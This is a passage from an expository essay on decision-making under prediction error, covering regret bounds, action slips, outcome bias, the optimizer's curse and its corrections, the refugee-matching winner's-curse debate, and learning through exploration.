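3. f(a) ≤ t(a) + e, because the prediction for a is within e of the truth.

Together these give t(b) ≤ t(a) + 2e, so regret is at most 2e. The limit is 2e rather than e because the predicted value can be too high by up to e for the chosen action and too low by up to e for the best one.

A case with two routes comes close to the limit:

| Route | Predicted time | True time |
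|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 29.9 | 34.9 |
| Route 2 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Both predictions are wrong by 5 minutes. The driver takes route 1, and her regret is 9.9 minutes. It is 0.1 below the maximum of 10 because she predicted that route 1 would be 0.1 minutes faster. In general, if no prediction is wrong by more than e, regret is at most 2e minus the chosen action's predicted lead over its nearest rival. If that lead is more than 2e, the chosen action is the best and regret is zero.

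If she had predicted 30.1 minutes for route 1, a change of 12 seconds, she would have taken route 2 and arrived almost ten minutes sooner. The predicted time for her chosen route would have risen only from 29.9 to 30 minutes. Her choice has to switch completely because she can't take a mixture of the two routes. A small change in predictions can have this effect only when two options look nearly equal, so an extra minute of checking is most useful then.

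The limit on disappointment holds for any choice rule, but the limit on regret depends on step 2. A satisficer who accepts any journey under 40 minutes might cycle for 35 minutes when the train takes 25, and so have a regret of 10 minutes even with perfect predictions. If the predictions are averages, both limits apply to averages and not to a single day. Both limits also describe only the worst case. Typical results tend to fall short of the prediction, because a rule that picks the highest prediction favours overestimates.

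### Wrong predictions, slips and chance

The expression t(k(f)) assumes that the agent does what it has chosen to do. People don't always manage this. Suppose that a commuter decides to take the bus and expects a journey of 28 minutes. She walks to the station out of habit, boards the train, and arrives after 50 minutes. If the bus in fact averages 30 minutes and the train 45, the gap of 22 minutes has three parts:

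| Source | Comparison | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The bus averages 30, not 28 | 2 |
| Action not carried out | She took the train (45), not the bus (30) | 15 |
| Chance | The train took 50 today, not 45 | 5 |

Psychologists call an error of the second kind a slip. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as doing something other than what one intended, and sorts about 1,000 incidents by how they arose. In one example, Norman means to drive to the fish shop, which is along almost the same route as his home. He theorises that skilled actions run mostly by themselves once a person has formed an intention. To get to the shop, he has to leave the familiar route, and the plan to do so must be active in his mind when he reaches the turning. If it isn't, he follows the familiar route home instead.

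Norman distinguishes slips from errors in decision-making and problem-solving. Later psychologists reserve the word "mistake" for these errors, in which a person does what she planned but the plan doesn't achieve its purpose. The commuter who took the train because she thought it was fastest made a mistake. Norman also describes an experimental text editor in which a user who typed the word "edit" in command mode, thinking she was in text mode, destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of recovering it. He classifies this as a slip because the user misjudged the situation while forming the intention. In a model of choice, however, it is in most respects a mistake, because she pressed exactly the keys she chose to press but wrongly predicted what they would do.

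An agent can also take its own slips into account. Suppose the commuter knows that the bus takes 30 minutes, the train 45 and the bicycle 35, but that when she decides on the bus, she takes the train out of habit 40% of the time. Deciding on the bus then leads to an average journey of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 45 = 36 minutes, so she should cycle. Her options are now decisions instead of journeys, and a slip is one possible outcome of a decision. Whether an error counts as a failure of prediction or of execution therefore depends partly on what the modeller counts as an action.

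Slips became important in game theory in 1975, when the economist Reinhard Selten asked which equilibria survive if players can tremble, meaning that they make a move they didn't intend, as if their hands shook, but do so extremely rarely. In the game from the discussion of choice rules, the first player picks L or R and the second replies l or r. If the second player plans to reply l to R and to toss a coin after L, the first player would get an average of 1.5 from L and gets 2 from R, so she plays R. Neither player can gain by changing only their own plan, because L is never played and the coin is never tossed.

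If the first player sometimes trembles, playing L by mistake, the coin does matter. After L, the second player gets 2 by replying r but averages only 1.5 by tossing the coin. So the plan to toss a coin fails Selten's test, however rare the trembles are, and the plan to reply r passes.

Unlike both kinds of error, chance can cause a gap even when the agent has predicted correctly and acted as intended, as with the commuter whose train is badly delayed one day in ten. But what looks like chance to one person can look like a wrong prediction to someone with more information. If the operator had announced the delay that morning, a commuter who read the announcement would have predicted the longer journey.

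The sociologist Robert Merton drew up a longer list for social action in an article of 1936, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five sources:

- Ignorance, when people don't know enough to foresee the results.
- Error, for example when people assume that what worked before will work again.
- What he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow.
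- Basic values, when people act because their values require it and not because of the consequences. His example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth, and wealth then weakened the thrift.
- Self-defeating predictions, when a public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that the masses would grow poorer, and Merton argued that this helped to spread organised labour, which slowed the process.

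Ignorance and error are ordinary faults in the prediction map. An agent too focused on an immediate interest may have a map that is accurate but leaves out parts of the outcome. Someone who acts on basic values may not use the map at all, so correcting it wouldn't change her action.

A self-defeating prediction is harder to correct, because the prediction itself changes which outcome each action leads to. If a traffic service announces that route 1 is faster, drivers crowd onto it until route 2 is faster. Announcing route 2 instead has the same effect in reverse. The service can be right only with a forecast that stays true after drivers react to it, such as equal times on both routes.

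### What the map in (A→B)→A stands for

All these explanations assume that the agent has its own prediction map, separate from the true one. People who work with Garrabrant's formula disagree about which map the part in brackets stands for.

A→B can be read subjectively, as the agent's belief about what its actions lead to, or objectively, as the actual configuration of the world. On the objective reading, an agent is something that tends to do whatever that configuration favours. Like Garrabrant's causal reading, this wrongly implies that the commuter takes the bus, k(t), that morning. It might describe her behaviour better over several months if she timed her journeys and changed her habits.

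But the facts about the bus can influence her only through something she observes or believes, so a full account of the objective reading has to bring beliefs back in. One way to do this is to divide the agent into two parts. The first part chooses a prediction map and the second uses that map to choose an action. If R is the set of real numbers, the first part has this type:

((A→B)→R)→(A→B)

The agent uses one selection function to decide what to believe and another to decide what to do. The first takes a score for how badly each possible prediction map fits the agent's observations, and returns a single map. This keeps the appeal of the objective reading, since the world shapes the action, while allowing the agent to be wrong.

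A different view starts from the idealised players of game theory, who know the rules of the game and each other's strategies. For them, f and t are the same by assumption. Describing a real person as such a player summarises a very complicated system, and the summary may not fit. On this view, a mismatch between the person's predictions and the world means the description of her as an agent no longer fits.

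That is a reasonable convention for analysing a game, but it loses too much in the commuter's case. She compares her options and would switch to the bus if someone told her about the delay, and the same kind of behaviour showed that the investor chose by prediction. Describing the commuter as an agent with one false belief explains why she boards the train, and we would lose that explanation if we stopped describing her as an agent.

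The commenter on *(A → B) → A* who introduced the true map suggested a third approach, measuring how similar the predicted and realised outcomes are. Another reader had proposed measuring the distance between prediction maps, then checking how a choice rule responds to two maps that are close together. A later comment described agency as a matter of degree, where an agent is a better consequentialist the more faithfully its choice follows from what its actions lead to.

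The two measurements can give different results. In the variation with the fast bus, the predicted and realised outcomes are identical, so comparing them shows no error, but comparing the maps shows an error of 20 minutes for the bus. The distance between the maps is therefore the better guide to what the agent may be missing, and the 2e limit uses it to bound the regret of an agent that maximises. This distance is also much harder to measure, because it requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

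### Whether to judge a choice by its prediction or its result

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The entry gives a partial cure a utility of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the results are:

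| Drug | Utility if B is the cure | Utility if C is the cure | Expected utility | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Almost everyone thinks that Jill should prescribe drug A, although it is the one drug that is certain not to be the best. The case therefore refutes the rule that an agent should do whatever is most likely to turn out best. It also shows that a single result can be misleading. If B is the cure, a reckless doctor who prescribes it has a regret of zero, and her patient does far better than the average outcome she predicted. A careful doctor who prescribes A has a regret of 10, so judging by results alone would make the reckless doctor's choice the better one.

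Some philosophers accept that verdict in one sense. In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) uses "objectivism" for the view that the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences, and "prospectivism" for the view that it is the best one given the unavoidable limits on what the agent can know. Jackson defended prospectivism by arguing that an ethical theory must include "a story from the inside of an agent". Jill can't follow the advice to prescribe the cure, because she doesn't know which drug it is.

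Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, replies that advice to maximise expected utility is even harder to follow than advice to maximise actual utility. To work out actual utility, Jill, a doctor choosing a drug, would need to know her alternatives, their consequences and the value of each. To work out expected utility, she would need to know every possible consequence of each alternative, with its value and probability. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, and couldn't list her options, let alone everything that might follow from them.

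Mason agrees that a theory's usefulness as a guide doesn't show that it is correct. What a reasonable doctor would do given Jill's evidence is no guide to a doctor who isn't reasonable. Mason instead defends prospectivism on the grounds that morality requires people to account for uncertainty when they rank their options. Feldman's objection removes one popular argument for expected utility. It has less force against the verdict about Jill, because she needs only a rough comparison of the three drugs to see that B and C aren't worth the risk.

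Objectivists also have to explain why a conscientious doctor would prescribe a drug that she knows isn't the best. Peter Graham's answer is that some wrongs are much more serious than others, so she commits a small wrong to avoid risking a grave one. He thinks that when people say she "ought" to prescribe drug A, they mean that it is the sensible means to her goals. In the same sense, the devil "ought" to cause a plague rather than an earthquake if the plague would produce more suffering.

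Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, replies to Graham that people would say Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she didn't care about acting morally, so the meaning of "ought" can't depend on her goals. Graham later appealed instead to the goals Jill ideally ought to have. Smith points out that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and that people here mean the moral one. Her objection succeeds against Graham's account of "ought", but she can still agree with him that one of the other drugs would in fact have been best. On her view, that drug is objectively right and the safe drug is subjectively right.

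Both judgements have uses. Mason notes that if Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug works, she can naturally say that prescribing B would have been right, because she wants to do better next time. The patient can just as sensibly say that Jill was right to play safe.

Judging a decision by its prediction can also be too lenient. If Jill had believed that drug B was safe because she hadn't read the research, her choice would have made sense given her beliefs, but she would have been careless in forming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what an agent ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence. To assess a decision fairly, we need to ask both whether the action made sense given f and whether f made sense given the evidence.

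### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey found that people judge a decision partly by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to operate. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

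The students rated both versions of each case, though not one right after the other. Many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect their ratings, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Another experiment used bets, so that nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. Forty people rated his thinking from −30 to 30:

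| His choice | What happens | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The bet | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The bet | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The bet would have won | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The bet would have lost | 15.1 |

In the last two rows, the man gets the $200 he predicted, so his disappointment is zero both times. Only his regret differs, at $100 if the bet would have won and zero if it would have lost. The ratings therefore depended on the outcome of an option he didn't take as well as on what he received. Across all the bets, the result of a bet he took changed the rating by about 10 points, and the result of one he declined changed it by about 5.

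In a further experiment, the better decision led to the worse outcome. Baron and Hershey asked students in a class on decision-making to imagine another student choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, but not after a red one. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student choose again and only one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

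The cause of the bias is less certain than its existence. Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision, but their measurements supported this in only some experiments. A few participants treated luck as a lasting trait of the doctor. Others may have doubted that they knew everything the doctor knew. The samples were small and mostly students, but FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Aiyer and colleagues successfully replicated the first experiment in 2023.

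Baron and Hershey think the bias comes partly from applying a sensible habit too broadly. Outside an experiment, an observer rarely knows what the decision-maker knew, and a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. That is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents but seldom successful launches. The evidence weakens as the observer learns more about the original prediction. Once she knows all the odds the doctor faced, the patient's death is no further evidence about whether the doctor chose well.

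## Why the chosen action tends to disappoint

Even if an agent's prediction for each action is right on average, its prediction for the action it chooses will usually be too optimistic. Suppose two routes to work both take 30 minutes. A commuter's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 minutes too low or 5 minutes too high, and she takes the route with the lower estimate. Four cases are equally likely:

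| Estimate for route 1 | Estimate for route 2 | Estimate for the route she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 |

Her estimates for each route average 30 minutes, which is correct. But her estimates for the route she takes average 27.5 minutes, because whenever one estimate is too low and the other too high, she takes the route whose estimate is too low. As a result, she arrives 2.5 minutes later than she predicted, on average.

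Writers on corporate finance noticed in the 1970s that estimates for the projects firms adopt tend to look overoptimistic in hindsight, because firms drop the projects with low estimates. In 1984, Richard Harrison and James March called the difference between a result and its estimate "postdecision surprise", so disappointment is a negative surprise. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its current name in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts didn't properly appreciate it. A similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, arises because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

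### Deriving the optimizer's curse

Suppose that outcomes are values and that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that f(x) would average t(x) if the agent could estimate action x many times. Let a be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is in fact best. Then:

1. f(a) − t(a) ≥ f(a) − t(b), because b is at least as good as a.
2. f(a) − t(b) ≥ f(b) − t(b), because the agent preferred a.
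3. f(b) − t(b) averages zero, because the true values alone determine which action is b, and the estimate for b is unbiased.

The left side of step 1 is the agent's disappointment, so the average disappointment can't be below zero. It is above zero whenever the errors could lead the agent to choose a worse action. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

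The two sides of step 1 differ by t(b) − t(a), which is the agent's regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, write this as an identity:

disappointment = (estimate for the chosen action − value of the best action) + regret

The routes are equally fast, so the commuter's regret is always zero and her disappointment comes entirely from the estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the agent is disappointed because it expects too much from its decision, not because it decides badly.

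### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's main example has three options, all with a true value of 0. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the errors were ten times larger, the expected disappointment would be 8.5.

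The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives about 2 for thirty.

The gap between expected and actual outcomes is smaller when the options share errors. If the commuter's estimates for both routes depend on the same traffic forecast, they may always be wrong in the same direction. Then only the top and bottom rows of her table can occur, and her estimate for the route she takes averages 30 minutes, which matches the actual travel time. If the errors always go in opposite directions, only the middle rows can occur, so she always expects 25 minutes and arrives 5 minutes late.

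The disappointment also shrinks as the options become more different, because errors are then less likely to affect the choice. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart, such as −1, 0 and 1. Their paper understated the results because of a mistake in the simulation, which they put right in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

| Distance between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Expected disappointment, corrected |
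|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction matters in practice because the original figures suggested that the problem nearly vanishes once the options differ moderately. Ben-Haim's notes, dated twelve years after the correction, still contain the old figures.

Regret is zero when all the options are equal, even though disappointment is then at its highest. At a distance of 1.0, the agent chooses a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so its average regret is at least 0.27.

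### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the option's true value before the agent sees the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior spread² / (prior spread² + error spread²)

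Here "spread" means standard deviation. The weight w is close to 1 when the estimate is accurate and close to 0 when it is mostly noise.

Suppose the true values of three options come from a distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and the errors also have a spread of 1. Then w is 1/2, so the agent should halve each estimate. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will therefore be disappointed by 0.60 on average. Halving the estimates removes this average disappointment.

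*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a general proof that the average disappointment is zero when the agent uses adjusted estimates. The agent makes the same choice in all the cases where it would see a particular set of estimates, and the adjusted estimate for that choice is by definition its average true value across those cases. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so it is zero overall.

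Even unbiased estimates need adjusting. In this example, the estimates for all options with a true value of 2 average 2, which is what "unbiased" means. But among all options with an estimate of 2, the average true value is only 1. The agent needs this second average because it knows the estimates, not the true values, when it chooses.

Halving every estimate doesn't change which is highest, so in this case the adjustment corrects the prediction without changing the choice. The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the prior has mean 5 and spread 2:

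| Option | Estimate | Error spread | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31 | 5 + 0.31 × 5 = 6.5 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 | 5 + 0.80 × 3 = 7.4 |

Option A has the higher estimate, but the agent should choose option B. The same proof shows that choosing by adjusted estimates gives results that are at least as good on average as choosing by unadjusted ones, and better if the two methods ever choose differently.

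A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a similar case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was labelled 50, which was almost exact. The labels on the other nine were much less reliable and ranged from 36 to 60, but each of those boxes held 45 coins. Someone going by the labels would take the box marked 60 and get fewer coins than the box marked 50 held.

### When the prior is wrong

The proof assumes that the agent's prior matches the distribution that the true values really come from. Suppose, as before, that the true spread is 1 and the error spread is 1, but that the agent may be mistaken about the true spread:

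| Spread the agent assumes | w | Average prediction for the chosen option | Average true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Extremely large | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent will still be disappointed if it isn't sceptical enough, and pleasantly surprised if it is too sceptical. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people's priors are usually too wide, because they reflect ignorance, so the adjustment tends to remove only part of the bias. Smith and Winkler suggest, among other things, shrinking estimates partly towards their own average, so that the results depend less on the agent's initial guess about the mean.

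All four agents in the table choose the same option, so their mistakes about the prior affect only their predictions. With options A and B, a wrong prior can also change the choice. If the agent assumes a spread of 6 instead of 2, the adjusted estimates are 9.0 for A and 7.9 for B, so it chooses A.

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because it is unclear where an agent would get these probabilities. In one alternative from his notes, the agent sets a minimum acceptable value and calculates how far each option could fall short of its estimate and still reach that minimum. It divides this shortfall by the option's typical error and chooses the option with the largest result. If the agent needs at least 6, the result is (10 − 6) / 3 = 1.33 for option A and (8 − 6) / 1 = 2 for option B, so it chooses B. If it needs more than 7, it chooses A. This rule, a form of satisficing, needs no prior,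 but it doesn't give the agent a value to expect.

### Choosing with one estimate and predicting with another

An agent with plenty of data can avoid priors by splitting the data in half, using one half to choose an option and the other to predict that option's value. If the errors in the two halves are independent, any luck that made the option look good in the first half does not carry over to the second. If the second set of estimates is also unbiased, the expected disappointment is zero.

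The drawback of splitting the data is that the agent chooses with less information. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. When the treatments were equally good or only slightly different, cross-fitting, a version of splitting in which the halves also swap roles, gave the least biased predictions. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimates did best. The uncorrected estimates were also best for keeping regret low, because all the data went into the choice. An agent can therefore reasonably use all its data to choose and still distrust its prediction for the chosen option.

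### Errors that splitting doesn't remove

Splitting the data helps with random errors, which differ from one half to the other, but not with mistakes that both halves lead to. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that such shared mistakes are common in research that uses past records to find better policies. Researchers typically fit a model that predicts the outcome of each possible decision, find the policy with the best predicted outcomes, and then use a model to estimate how much the policy would gain. They need predictions because the records show only the outcomes of decisions people actually made.

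To see how widespread the practice is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55 that reported a gain from an optimised policy. All but two of the 55 calculated the gain from a predictive model. Of those 53, 35 used the very model that had selected the policy. Many gave no justification for this, but those that did usually gave one or more of four:

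- The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated. In other words, it predicts well, changes little when researchers refit it to different samples, and gives probabilities that match how often things happen.
- The past decisions were random, so the people who received one treatment were similar to those who received another.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent the truth.
- The researchers used separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

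Bastani and colleagues show with two constructed examples that these conditions don't prevent false gains. In the first, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until it peaks, then falls sharply to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose doses run from 0 to 1 and the benefit peaks at 100 for a dose of 0.99. A researcher with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6, but it predicts the greatest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the actual benefit is zero.

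A second sample would produce the same line and the same prediction of 99.5, so splitting the data would not change the result. The line is badly wrong only for doses above 0.99, which are too rare to affect its overall accuracy much, but the search for the best dose ends in that range.

A straight line is the wrong type of model for this treatment, so the example doesn't meet the third condition. The other example meets all four. In it, a trait such as skill in English helps refugees equally in cities A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B, so the records can't show clearly whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B. Many statistical methods deal with such uncertainty by regularisation, which keeps a model's coefficients small to stop it from fitting noise. Here, regularisation makes the model treat half of the trait's effect as general and half as specific to B.

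The model then predicts that people who score low on the trait would do better in A, where the trait seems to matter less. Sending them there achieves nothing. A model fitted to separate data would attribute outcomes in the same way and so confirm the false gain. With enough records from A, the mistake would disappear.

### The refugee-matching study

Their main test is refugee placement in the United States. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using past employment records to predict where each refugee would be most likely to find work, and assigning refugees to locations accordingly. Published estimates of the resulting increase in employment range from 22% to 75%, and all of them come from predictive models.

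Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar setting with 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise expected employment. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. For example, suppose two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Both possible assignments give the same expected number of refugees in work, 0.7.

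| Refugee | Chance of work in location 1 (score 0.4) | Chance of work in location 2 (score 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee 1 (score 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refugee 2 (score 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If refugee 1 goes to location 1 and refugee 2 to location 2, the expected number of jobs is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If they swap, it is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Whenever every location is full, reassigning people changes each person's chance of finding work but not the expected number who find it.

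Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With the type of model that Bansak and colleagues had used in 2018, the predicted increase in employment was about 60%, although the true increase was zero. Two other types of model predicted smaller false gains. Bastani and colleagues also evaluated the assignments with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data. This removed most of the false gain for one type of model and reduced it for another, but did not reduce it for the third.

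They also used inverse probability weighting, which doesn't rely on predictions. It counts only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. For instance, if a location receives 2% of refugees at random, each match there stands for 50 people. The estimates were right on average, but with so many locations there were few matches, so the estimates varied too much to be useful.

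The simulation shows that the usual way of evaluating refugee matching can show a large gain when there is none. It doesn't show that matching real refugees fails, and Bastani and colleagues say so.

### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They applied inverse probability weighting to real placements, which they describe as close to random. They also used a combined method that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the model's errors on the matched refugees. This method is reliable if the placement probabilities are right, even when the model is unreliable.

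The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The employment rate without matching was 33.7% in the original data and 34.2% in the newer data.

| Method | Original data and model | Newer data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Combined method | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

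Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with different methods for estimating the placement probabilities, grouping small locations and assigning refugees. The gains estimated by inverse probability weighting ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. All the estimated gains were positive, and most of the confidence intervals excluded zero. The model's own predictions weren't consistently higher than the other estimates.

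Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not drive their 2018 results. The evidence makes it likely that matching helps, although the analyses reuse many of the same refugees, so they aren't independent confirmations. The evidence on how far the model overestimated the gain is much weaker, because an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 points is compatible with the predicted gain of 13.2 but also with a true gain of 5, which would be less than half of the prediction.

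They suggest that their models may have avoided the curse because the fitting methods pull predictions towards the average, much as a prior does. A model that understates how much better some refugees would do in certain locations can still find a good assignment while predicting too small a gain. But even strong regularisation may not prevent disappointment, because its effect depends on which differences it flattens. In the example of cities A and B, it produced a false gain.

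Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with medium-sized data sets, which are large enough to make a model look accurate but too small to check its chosen policy without relying on predictions. In an earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), they propose taking that check into account when choosing the policy. A policy that differs greatly from past practice has few matching cases in the records, so its predicted gain is hard to confirm. Their method lets the decision-maker give up some of the predicted gain for a policy that is closer to past practice and more likely to pass a statistical test on new data.

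## What an agent learns from the outcomes it gets

Each time an agent chooses, it can check only its prediction about the option it chose. A commuter who takes the train, for example, never finds out how long the bus would have taken.

### Scoring the forecast for the chosen action

An agent that learns needs a way to revise its prediction map as well as a rule for choosing. In the two-part agent described earlier, the forecasting part and the choosing part work together over many rounds as follows:

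1. The forecasting part returns a map that gives each action a probability for every outcome.
2. The choosing part applies its rule to this map and returns an action.
3. The agent takes the action and observes the outcome.
4. The agent scores its forecast for that action against the outcome.
5. The forecasting part uses this score and the earlier ones to select the next map.

One common score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the commuter gave the train a 90% chance of being on time and it was late, her score is ln 0.1, or −2.30. If she had said 60%, the score would have been ln 0.4, or −0.92. The score measures accuracy and doesn't depend on how much she minded being late, so what she wants doesn't affect her forecasts.

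Her forecast for the bus doesn't affect the score either. If two maps agree about the train, but one gives the bus a 95% chance of being on time and the other gives it 20%, they get the same score every day she takes the train.

### How an error can last

Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise pays nothing. An agent tries each option once, and B pays nothing. If the agent predicts that each option will pay its average so far, it predicts 0.5 for A and 0 for B. It then takes A in every later round and always gets the 0.5 it predicted, but it earns an average of 0.2 less per round than it would by taking B.

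A less hasty agent can also get stuck. If it starts out treating every success rate for B as equally likely, one failure lowers its estimate of B's chance of paying to 1/3. That is still below 0.5, so if the agent considers only the next payment, it never tries B again.

Exploration means taking an action that looks worse in order to learn about it. Suppose option A yields 0.5 on average and option B yields 0.7, but the agent starts out thinking A is better. If in one round out of ten it takes the option it currently thinks is worse, it averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52 at first. Once it has learned that B is better, it averages 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. That is 0.02 a round less than it would get by always choosing B, so it does best to explore less as it learns more.

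Repeated choices tend to correct the overestimates behind the optimizer's curse, but they leave underestimates of rejected options in place. If B paid only 30% of the time but happened to pay on its first trial, the agent would choose B, soon see B's average fall below 0.5, and go back to A.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example of an overestimate that corrects itself. A peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4 units. The ruler takes all 4 units in wartime and 1 unit in peacetime, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 units on average, so he plants. The ruler's records show an income of 4 from high taxes and 1 from low taxes, so an adviser recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then stops planting, and the ruler gets nothing.

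The ruler predicted an income of 4 and can see at once that the prediction was wrong, but a ruler who underestimated a good policy and rejected it would see nothing unusual. Even so, Fudenberg and Levine find that trying a bad policy can do more harm than failing to try a good one when agents are patient enough to explore.

### Two players who predict each other

In a game, the outcome of each player's action depends on what the other players do. In *(A → B) → A*, Garrabrant describes the loop this creates between two players. The first player's action determines which outcome each of the second player's actions would bring. The second player's choice rule takes this mapping from actions to outcomes and selects an action, which determines the first player's mapping.

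Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, each keeping to the window side or the wall side. They can pass only if they choose different sides. If the first takes the window side, the second does best to take the wall side, and the first then has no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given what they predict, and every prediction is correct. Since each knows what the other will do, each is also right about what would have happened on the side they didn't take.

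Players who learn from experience don't always get there. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe a game of this kind in which each player predicts the other's next move from the frequency of past moves. Suppose each starts as if they had seen the other take the window side once and the wall side about 1.4 times. The rounds then go as follows:

| Round | Weight on "window" | Weight on "wall" | Each predicts the other will probably take | Both take |
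|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Wall | Window |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | Window | Wall |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | Wall | Window |

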